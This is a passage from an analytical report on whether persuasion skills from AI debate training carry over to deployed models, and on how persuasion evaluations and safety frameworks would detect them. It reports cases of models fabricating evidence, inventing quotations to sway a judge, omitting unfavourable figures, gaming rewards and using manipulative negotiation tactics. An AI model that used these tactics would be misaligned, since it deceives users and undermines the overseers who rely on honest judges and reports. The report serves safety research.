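Newer models show a similar spread. The persuader in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) trained against Qwen3-14B, which accepted its proposals 52% of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna accepted them 75% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 45%. Luna may be easier to persuade, so its higher rate doesn't mean that the persuader was more skilled with Luna than with Qwen. The trained persuader also beat every prompted persuader in the comparison with all three listeners, which is better evidence that its skill carries over.

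Neither experiment involved an opponent. The best evidence about debaters still comes from Arnesen and colleagues, who found that win rates with the training judge closely matched those with GPT-4o. Skills therefore often transfer from one model judge to another, though how much is hard to predict.

### New topics

After their courtroom training, the AI prosecutors in Wei and colleagues' study also fabricated more when selling houses and giving nutrition advice. Those roles still called for persuasion, but on topics unrelated to criminal trials.

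Good habits may also generalise. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of selecting prompts for debaters, using the reading questions from the 2024 experiments. Both methods began with 35 short prompts in seven families, including rational argument, emotional appeal and deception. In each of 20 generations, debaters using the prompts competed, the lower-scoring half of the prompts dropped out, and a model wrote variations on the rest. One method scored prompts by whether their debaters won, and the other by whether the two debaters together led the judge to the correct answer.

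Reedi and colleagues measured the generalisation gap, the difference in accuracy between the questions used for selection and new ones. Selecting for persuasion produced a smaller gap than selecting for truth in 83% of the conditions (combinations of three model sizes and four question sets), by up to 13.94 percentage points. They suggest that a debater that must convince a sceptical judge learns to give reasons, and that reasons are more useful on a new question than a memorised answer.

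A method can also shrink the gap between practice and new questions by doing worse on the practice questions, so a small gap isn't always an advantage. A method that scores 71% on practice questions and 70% on new ones has a much smaller gap than one that scores 80% and 70%, but it is no better on new questions. Selection for truth often scored higher on the practice questions, but selection for persuasion frequently matched or beat it on new ones, so part of the benefit of selecting for persuasion looks real. That benefit was most consistent in the smallest model and, in the largest, with small question sets. The smallest sets had only three questions, which makes memorising easy.

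In one run of the same experiment, using the smallest model, prompts for rational argument led for most of the contest, but prompts for deception overtook them in the last two generations. The deception prompts had started from instructions such as "You invent data". Reedi and colleagues advise against optimising for persuasion alone, because it can encourage deception.

All the questions came from one reading test, so the result covers new stories but not new subjects. The model's weights also never changed. A developer can delete a deceptive prompt, but has no equally simple way to remove a habit trained into the weights.

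### A private conversation without an opponent

Suppose that in half of its speeches a debater leaves out the five cities where shop takings fell, and its opponent mentions them in 80% of those debates. The judge then decides without hearing about the cities in only 10% of debates. If the model keeps this habit in private conversations, where no opponent can correct it, half of its users never hear about the cities, so the same conduct misleads five times as often.

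The model may also have learned from debating an opponent to mention unfavourable figures before the opponent does. This habit would protect users if it carried over to conversations with them. But the model could instead learn to mention such figures only when an opponent will reply, since its instructions usually reveal whether it is in a debate.

The main training experiments don't show which of these happens. Arnesen and colleagues trained their debaters and consultants separately. Kenton and colleagues measured the accuracy of the solver's first answers, but not how a model trained in debate would on its own persuade a listener.

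### People in place of models

Some skills learned from simulated judges also work on people. Human readers preferred product descriptions from El and Zou's trained models about as often as the simulated customers had. This evidence is direct, but it concerns advertising copy, and the advantage was small.

Other evidence suggests that transfer will be uneven. Chen and colleagues found that models deciding whether a reply was persuasive gave too much weight to topical overlap with the original post and too little to novelty. A debater trained on such a judge could learn to repeat the judge's terms instead of saying something new, which people might find dull. All the models were also harder to persuade as outside observers than when playing the person addressed. A debate judge is usually an observer, while a user is the person addressed, so if the same is true of people, tactics that barely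 work on a judge could work better on a user. However, Chen and colleagues tested this change of perspective only in models.

Cheng and You recruited 45 people to read 149 conversations and assess whether the listener model had changed its mind in a reasonable way. The participants found its changes plausible, which supports using the model as a stand-in for people, but nobody tried to persuade the participants themselves. Cheng and You also mention earlier work by Anthropic in which models' persuasiveness scores matched human judgments poorly.

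Developers can avoid a change in audience by training on people's reactions from the start, but this has its own risks. Kenton and colleagues cite a finding by Wen and colleagues that training on human feedback can reward convincing but factually flawed answers. Wei and colleagues cite work by Williams and colleagues in which models became more deceptive when optimised against human feedback. Both findings concern ordinary answers, with no opponent to challenge them. They make it more plausible that a debater trained on people's verdicts would learn to mislead people, but they don't show that an opponent would fail to prevent this.

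### Persuasion that nobody requested

Narrow training can change a model's behaviour well outside the task. In what researchers call emergent misalignment, training a model on one kind of bad answer, such as insecure computer code, leads to harmful behaviour on unrelated tasks. Learning to cheat a reward can have the same effect, according to work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) that Kenton and colleagues cite. A debater that exploits its judge is also cheating a reward, so the finding gives some reason to expect side effects outside debates.

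Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, asked whether such side effects include dishonesty. They fine-tuned open models on wrong answers about code, mathematics or medicine. In their main test, they first asked a model a neutral question to find out what it believed, then asked again in a situation that gave it a reason to lie. In one example, a model assured customers that the health product it was selling was safe, despite having indicated otherwise when asked neutrally. On one part of this test, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model scored 55.1 for honesty after training on correct medical answers and 38.0 after training on wrong ones. Most comparisons also showed lower honesty after training on wrong answers, but one with mathematics data showed the reverse.

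Another of their experiments is closer to debate training because the training signal was a listener's approval. The Llama model acted as a therapist, and GPT-4o-mini played users with problems such as an urge to return to binge drinking. Some users were "biased", meaning they leaned towards the harmful choice. The simulated users rated their satisfaction after each conversation, and Hu and colleagues trained the therapist to imitate the 10,000 highest-rated conversations.

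On a separate deception test, the resulting model deceived in 27.9% of cases when all the users had been benign, 30.5% when a tenth had been biased, 33.5% when half had been and 36.5% when all had been. Hu and colleagues stress that a biased tenth is enough to do damage, but the first increase could easily be chance. The published percentages fit a test of about 180 items, so that increase amounts to about four more deceptive answers. The increase with only biased users amounts to about fifteen and is more credible, particularly since the half-biased group gave an intermediate result.

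Wei and colleagues cite this work as evidence that deception can spread to unrelated domains. The work does support that claim, but its models had learned from wrong answers or indulgent therapy, not from winning arguments. The tests also gave the models a reason to lie, while a neutral question about the car ban does not.

A deceptive answer to a neutral question isn't necessarily a product of debate training either. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, found deception in about 26% of dialogue turns by eight existing models whose instructions seemed benign. Those instructions could still include a goal such as convincing a buyer to view a house. To isolate the effect of debate training, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after it.

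Many real tasks fall between a request to persuade and a neutral question. Vending-Bench 2, for example, tests how well a model runs a business, including by negotiating with suppliers. Wei and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 used misaligned tactics in those negotiations to get better prices. Persuasion could help the model reach its goal, and that may be enough to bring out a skill learned in debate even if nobody mentions persuasion.

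### Deploying only the solver's first answer

Kenton and colleagues' plan to deploy only the first answer from Alice, the solver, could keep many of these skills out of conversations with users. It also avoids much of the problem of deploying a debater without its opponent. Alice writes that answer before Bob, the critic, has said anything, so removing Bob hardly changes Alice's situation.

However, Alice and Bob share one set of weights, so discarding Bob's speeches doesn't undo what the model learned in that role. The deployed model may therefore still be able to bluff, and a user or a new task could prompt it to do so.

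Kenton and colleagues' case for debate strengthens this objection. They worry that a coding model rewarded for tampering with its tests could come to act as if the ends justify the means, and they see preventing such side effects as the main benefit of debate. Bob was also rewarded for misconduct when his invented quotations persuaded the weakened judge, so if rewarded cheating can spread to Alice's other behaviour, it can spread to Bob's too.

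Stopping training early would probably not help. Kenton and colleagues matched versions of Alice and Bob from different stages of training against each other. Bob improved for roughly the first quarter of the run, and Alice for about the first 40%. Bob had already learned most of its tactics by the time Alice's answers were at their best.

The tactics may be specific to Bob's role. The model behaved differently under the two prompts despite having the same weights, which suggests that it learned to keep the roles apart. But Alice also used capital letters and accusations when it had a rebuttal to write. Alice could have picked up this habit from Bob, or learned it independently, since it was also rewarded for winning with the rebuttal.

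An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on this separation. Suppose a bluff appears in 1% of the model's responses in every role, and training raises its share to 50% in Bob's role. Its odds there rise 99-fold, from 1:99 to 1:1. If half of that change, measured in log-odds, carries over to conversations with users, the odds there rise about 10-fold (√99), and the bluff appears in about 9% of responses. If only a tenth carries over, it appears in about 1.6%. Users can therefore see a large increase even when the roles look very different, though training Alice could push the share back down.

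Developers could also train Bob as a separate model. Kenton and colleagues note that this would double the memory required, but it would keep what the critic learns out of the deployed weights. Alice would still be rewarded for convincing the judge, since they describe their protocol as requiring an overwhelmingly convincing solution from her. In mathematics, being correct is a good way to convince the judge, but on the car ban, Alice could make her first answer more convincing by leaving out the five unfavourable cities, and the deployed model would give users that answer. If the developer assigns the two sides to different models, both learn to be advocates and neither is an obvious choice for deployment.

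Later safety training might remove any manipulation skills that remain. Abdulhai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to penalize deception and report 77.6% less deception than in other instruction-tuned models. Their measure compares what a listener believes with the true facts, such as the features of a house. A developer could similarly penalize a model for misleading listeners about the shop takings on file, but not about the value of quiet streets. General training on human feedback seems less dependable, since models trained this way still deceived at an average rate of 43% in their tests.

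Safety training might hold up better if it comes after the training that rewards persuasion. Wei and colleagues taught their prosecutors good habits, which wore off because the prosecutors were later rewarded for persuasion. But they didn't test the reverse order, and Abdulhai and colleagues point to earlier work in which deceptive behaviour survived safety training.

A fairly simple experiment could settle much of this dispute. Researchers would train one solver that shares weights with its critic and another that doesn't, then give both solvers and the model they started from the file on eight cities and ask each a neutral question about the car ban. If the solver with shared weights left out unfavourable figures more often than the other solver, the critic's habits would have carried over to it. If both solvers left out more than the starting model, the solver's own reward would be the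 more likely cause.

### A verdict on each step

| Change from training to use | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A new judge | Shown between models | Trained persuaders and debaters also did well with unfamiliar model judges, by varying amounts |
| A new topic | Shown for lone persuaders, suggested for debaters | Fabrication spread from trials to sales and nutrition advice, but those models never faced an opponent |
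| No opponent | Untested in these experiments | Nobody measured how debate-trained models persuade a listener alone |
| A human instead of a model | Suggested | Trained advertising copy worked on people, but people and models respond to different cues |
| Persuasion that nobody requested | Suggested for dishonesty, untested for debate skills | Other narrow training made models less honest, in tests that gave them a reason to lie |

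The evidence is therefore stronger for deliberate misuse than for accidental harm. A campaign using a debate-trained model can ask it to persuade people on any topic the campaign chooses. For accidental harm, the model would also have to start using the skill on ordinary users without being asked, and that step has the least direct evidence.

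## What persuasion evaluations measure and what they would miss

A developer checking whether debate training had made a model dangerous to users would probably run a persuasion evaluation. It would have to measure efficacy to cover campaigns that misuse the model, and propensity to cover unintended harm. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both in a study of Gemini 3 Pro, published in March 2026, with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The study was not about debate training, but its method is a good example of what a careful developer might do before a release.

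### Testing Gemini 3 Pro on people

The researchers ran nine experiments, covering public policy, finance and health in each country. Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic and gave their opinion again. In the policy experiments, they said how much they supported a proposal. In finance, they divided a hypothetical $1,000 (or a local equivalent) between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented supplements. For example, one sleep aid worked quickly but could leave people groggy, while the other was slower and milder.

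About a third of the participants learned about the topic from a set of cards. Another third exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini, which had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and was told not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. The rest also talked to Gemini, which again had a hidden goal but was told to pursue it with specific manipulative tactics.

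Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as "flipped" if a participant started on the opposite side of 50 from the model's goal and moved to the model's side. For participants who started neutral or already on the model's side, they counted whether the belief grew stronger. They compared the groups using odds ratios. If 40% of people flipped after talking to the model and 25% after reading the cards, the odds ratio would be (0.40/0.60) / (0.25/0.75) = 2.

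They also tested whether people would act on their opinions. Participants could sign a petition or ask to consult an adviser, and then commit money. In the policy experiments, they could donate part of a promised bonus of $3, £3 or ₹180 to a campaign group. In finance, they could stake a smaller bonus on the investment strategy they had just chosen, and in health, they could trade some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, but the researchers explained this only afterwards, so participants made their choices believing the money was at stake.

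The table compares the two Gemini conditions with the cards. "Goal only" means that Gemini had no instructions to manipulate.

| Topic | Stronger belief | Flipped belief | Petition or adviser | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | More common in both conditions | More common in both conditions | More common in both conditions | No significant difference |
| Finance | More common in both, most of all with instructions to manipulate | More common in both conditions | No significant difference | More common in both conditions |
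| Health | Less common with the goal only | More common only with instructions to manipulate | No significant difference | No significant difference |

A test in one field is therefore a poor guide to another. Part of the difference between topics may come from the comparison group, because the health cards, which presented the information as reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive. Results also varied by country. Participants in India were more likely than others to commit to an action on policy and health, although their beliefs strengthened less often.

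Two features of these measures matter for a debate-trained model. They ignore even large movements that stop short of the midpoint, so a participant's move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip but a move from 10 to 45 does not. The cards also favoured one option, so the comparison shows what a conversation adds to one-sided information, not how far one-sided information itself misleads people.

### Cue frequency and success

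To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues had a language model search Gemini's replies for eight manipulative cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other people or treating them as outsiders
- making people doubt their environment
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

They did this only for public policy, where they had checked the model's labels against human annotations.

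Gemini used at least one cue in 30.3% of its replies when it was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only a goal. A listener hears several replies, and if cues appeared independently in each, a conversation with five replies would have an 84% chance of containing at least one cue with the instructions and a 37% chance without them. The true figures are probably lower, because cues will have clustered in some conversations.

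Gemini was not significantly more persuasive about public policy when it used more than three times as many manipulative cues. In finance and health, instructions to manipulate raised one of the belief measures, but the researchers hadn't counted cues in those domains. They conclude that how often a model manipulates does not consistently predict whether it succeeds.

The policy result does not rule out a modest effect. If the three topics had equal numbers of participants, each condition had about 1,120 people. Each belief measure applied to only some of them. With 560 people in each group, the experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 8 percentage points around a rate of 50%. It could easily have missed a difference of 3 or 4 percentage points.

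People were less likely to move towards Gemini's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned others or cast doubt on the listener's environment. Gemini may have turned to fear and guilt when a listener was already resisting, which would produce the same pattern even if the appeals worked. The researchers also did not correct for the number of correlations they tested. Still, a developer who penalised only appeals to fear and guilt, two of the three most common cues, might remove tactics that do little to persuade people and leave more effective ones.

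### Manipulation in different tasks

Propensity also depends on the task. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested six models in 13,590 simulated scenarios across six tasks. In one task, a seller answered five factual questions about a product that might have known defects. In another, a debater defended a false claim before three simulated jurors while Claude Opus 4.7 argued for the truth. The researchers varied the instructions (from prohibiting manipulation to permitting it), the reward for success, and how much the model needed to manipulate to succeed.

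For each of the first five tasks, the researchers ranked the models by how much they manipulated when the instructions allowed it. The rank correlation between two tasks is 1 if the models come in the same order on both, and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. It averaged 0.055 over the ten pairs of tasks. The most manipulative model in the debates was the least manipulative as a seller, and the correlation between those two tasks was −0.54.

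With only six models, individual correlations mean little, because the correlation between two unrelated rankings would often be at least 0.45 away from 0. The average over ten pairs is more informative and makes a strong common ranking unlikely. But the tasks also measured different things. The sales score was the share of answers that were misleading or false, which measures propensity. The debate score was whether the jurors' beliefs moved at least 10 points on a 100-point scale towards the false claim, which is closer to efficacy. Akbulut and colleagues' results would lead one to expect low agreement between those two scores, even if each model's habits were stable.

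Developers testing a debate-trained model may find it more useful to know what drove the behaviour. When the task was to misrepresent facts, the difficulty of the case usually mattered more than the instructions or the reward. In the debates, difficulty was defined by how far the jurors already leaned against the claim, and it mattered four times as much as the reward and eight times as much as the instructions. When the task was to misrepresent one's own future actions, instructions and rewards mattered more. Zaman and colleagues correctly predicted the group a sixth task would fall into, but with so few tasks the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.106).

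A debate about the car ban belongs with the factual tasks, so an evaluator should vary how strong a case the model has to defend. A model may describe the file on eight cities fairly when shop takings rose in six of them, but selectively when they rose in only three.

### What developers and the EU have committed to

Google DeepMind (2025) added an explicit threshold for manipulation to the company's safety framework in September 2025, and version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, keeps it. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, and this can reasonably be expected to cause additional harm at severe scale. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says that research on it is at an early stage. The framework treats manipulation at this level as a misuse risk, so the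 threshold concerns what someone could do with the model, not how often the model manipulates people unasked.

Google commits to a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. For later versions, it tests checkpoints (saved copies of the model) at the end of a post-training run to see whether capabilities have risen materially. These checks consider the model's size, origin and scores on general benchmarks. Debate training could make a model much more persuasive without improving its scores in coding or science, so the checks might not lead to a new manipulation test. Google says it may add shorter versions of its dedicated tests, but does not promise to.

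OpenAI, by contrast, stopped tracking persuasion under its framework. The first version covered persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published in April of that year, removed persuasion and did not include it among the "research categories" that OpenAI continues to study. The framework now covers only severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI says that persuasion does not fit the criteria and that many of its risks need society-wide solutions. It relies instead on its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

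Under the same document, fine-tuned versions of a model found to be below the "High" risk level ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to think their capabilities have risen significantly. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, criticised it for no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models. A debate-trained model is a fine-tuned model, so this change would matter here even if persuasion had not been removed.

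*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the company's April 2025 announcement when assessing a new model's cybersecurity risk. In late October, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, around five values that include honesty and human agency. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that models should help users make their own decisions, and that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't fully meet the new standard. Unlike a threshold for severe harm, this kind of rule covers ordinary conversations, but it doesn't specify how persuasive a model must be before OpenAI has to act.

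In 2024, Anthropic published research on how persuasive its models were, which Akbulut and colleagues cite among developers' public references to manipulation and related subjects. Measuring persuasiveness does not by itself commit a company to hold back a model that scores too high. Anthropic has made a more specific commitment about weapons. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) quotes its pledge to identify models that "significantly help" people deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

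The EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative practices such as subliminal techniques only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. They argue that a test before release also needs to examine the process, partly because a developer can observe a model's behaviour at that stage but not yet its effects on society. A definition based on outcomes also fits debate training poorly. A debater that learns to leave out the five unfavourable cities may mislead users slightly in millions of conversations without significantly harming any one of them.

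### What a test of the released model could miss

Persuasion evaluations can easily miss skills that a model uses only in the debater role. A prompt in debate training usually mentions an opponent, a judge and a limited number of turns, and the model may argue differently when these are missing. Kenton and colleagues' model behaved quite differently as Alice than as Bob. An evaluator could reuse the training prompts, remove the opponent, the judge and the turn limit one at a time, and see when the behaviour disappears. If it persists when the prompt is just an ordinary request for advice, users are likely to encounter it.

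Akbulut and colleagues' conditions leave two gaps. The instructions to manipulate named specific tactics, so the results measure how well a model carries out tactics researchers already know. A debater rewarded over thousands of verdicts might have found others. An open-ended instruction to win the listener over would be more likely to bring those out. Every Gemini model in the experiments was also given a goal, so the 8.8% rate does not measure how often a model would manipulate someone who simply asked what a car ban would do to local shops.

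Testing only the final version can also hide what debate training did. Developers often add safety training near the end, and a model may then refuse to manipulate people while keeping most of its ability to do so. Anyone who can fine-tune the model might easily restore the behaviour. Testing the model before debate training, after debate training and after safety training will show whether the skill appeared and whether safety training removed it or only made the model less likely to use it. This costs more, since efficacy tests need new participants for each checkpoint. A cheaper compromise is to measure propensity at every checkpoint and efficacy at a few.

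Selective evidence can pass both kinds of test. It isn't among the eight cues, and fact-checking doesn't catch it. An efficacy test doesn't depend on a list of tactics, so it would probably show that such speeches persuade people. But a clearer and fairer argument could get the same score, and the developer could tell which it was only by comparing the speech with the full file.

Simulated users are a cheap way to run more tests, but they can distort the results. Akbulut and colleagues generated artificial conversations to extend their data, and manipulative cues were more frequent in these than in conversations with real participants. If that holds for other models, simulations are useful for finding manipulative tactics but will exaggerate how often people encounter them.

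### A debate-trained model as a stronger test

Debate training could also be part of the evaluation, because a model may be able to do much more after some training than it does when prompted. For the risks it does track, OpenAI tries to approximate the full capability an attacker could extract, and its framework gives fine-tuning as an example of how to test a model if the company plans to release the weights. A developer could apply the same principle to persuasion by training a copy of the model to win debates on contested questions and testing the copy on people. If even the copy were barely more persuasive than the original, that would be better evidence of safety than results from prompting alone.

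The objection is that this training creates the capability it measures, leaving the developer with a copy of the model that has learned to manipulate people. Someone could steal that copy, or the developer could be tempted to use it in a product because people find it convincing. A high score would also be hard to interpret, because it would come from a model trained to persuade, while the model the developer means to release has had no such training.

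The strength of the objection depends on who else could do the training. If the weights will be public, anyone with modest resources can train their own persuader, as Wei and colleagues did with small open models in 100 steps, and the developer's copy shows what others could soon make. If outsiders can only send prompts, the developer's copy is more persuasive than anything they could obtain, so the test creates a danger to measure a mostly hypothetical threat. It would then be more sensible to train a small model first, and a large one only if the small one showed a worrying effect.

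A low score would also be inconclusive, because the training might have failed or the copy might have learned to exploit a model judge in ways that don't persuade people. The developer would first need to confirm that the copy wins more debates than the original, preferably in front of judges it never trained with.

### An illustrative comparison of four versions

To separate the effects of debate training from those of its subject matter and format, researchers could, for example, train three versions of one base model, using the same judge model and the same amount of training for each. The rewards would depend only on the judge's verdicts, including in mathematics.

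| Version | Training | What a comparison with contested debate would show |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None beyond the base model | The total effect of the training |
| Mathematics debate | Opposed debaters, questions with known answers | Whether contested questions teach different habits from mathematics |
| Contested debate | Opposed debaters with assigned sides | (the version of interest) |
| Contested consultancy | One speaker with an assigned side and no reply | What the opponent prevents or encourages |

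Each participant would talk to one version about a topic that no version had trained on, such as the car ban. All versions would have the file on eight cities and instructions to argue for the ban. Participants would rate their support from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, then read the complete file and rate their support again. A large reversal after reading the file would suggest that the conversation had misled them. To measure propensity, the researchers would also ask every version neutral questions about the file and count how often it left out the unfavourable cities.

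The number of participants depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. For two versions, the standard formula is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / *d*²

where *n* is the number of people per version, SD is the standard deviation of their ratings and *d* is the difference in average ratings. The figure 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so that if two versions were equally persuasive, the test would wrongly report a difference one time in 20. The figure 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test would detect a real difference of size *d* four times out of five. With SD = 25 and *d* = 3, *n* is about 1,090, or 4,360 people for the four versions.

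Assuming a difference of three points may be too optimistic. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, choosing replies with a reward model added 2.3 points to the effect of open models and 0.6 to that of commercial ones. With 1,090 people per version, a difference of 2.3 points would be significant only about 57% of the time. Reaching 80% power would take about 1,850 people per version for a difference of 2.3 points and more than 27,000 for 0.6. However, researchers can adjust for each person's first rating, which explains some of the variation in the second. If the two ratings had a correlation of 0.7, this would cut the required numbers by about half.

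A safety test must also be able to support the conclusion that a dangerous effect is absent. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm, and recommend at least 95% power, which raises the required sample to about 1,805 people per version. They also say that a nonsignificant result should not count as evidence of safety, and recommend equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out any effect larger than a limit fixed in advance. If the limit is 3 points in either direction and the two versions are equally persuasive, 1,805 people per version would also give the equivalence test a 95% chance of ruling out a larger difference.

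More participants can't compensate for having only one training run per method, because two runs of the same method can turn out differently by chance. If the persuasive effect varied between runs of the same method with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two methods with one run each would have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points for that reason alone. That is almost as large as the effect the researchers hoped to detect. Five runs per method would reduce it to about 1.3 points. The same participants could be spread over the five runs, so the extra runs would mainly require more computing.

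Measuring propensity takes far fewer resources. If the untrained version left out the unfavourable cities in 10% of its neutral answers and a trained version did so in 15%, about 680 answers from each would be enough to detect the difference with 80% power. The answers would have to cover many files and topics, because 680 answers about one car ban would show only how the model treats that ban.

Mathematics and contested questions differ in subject as well as in whether they have an answer key. If training on contested debates produced the more persuasive model, the reason might be that that model had more practice in writing about public policy. A fifth version, trained on policy questions with known answers, would help to separate the effect of the subject from the effect of having no answer key.

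The most worrying result would be for both contested versions to leave out more unfavourable figures than the untrained one, and for their listeners to change their minds after seeing the file. That would mean the opponent had not prevented the omissions. If only the consultancy version did this, debate would have protected its users as its advocates hope. If the debate version persuaded more people without omitting more, and its listeners kept their new opinions after reading the file, it would most likely have learned to argue better.
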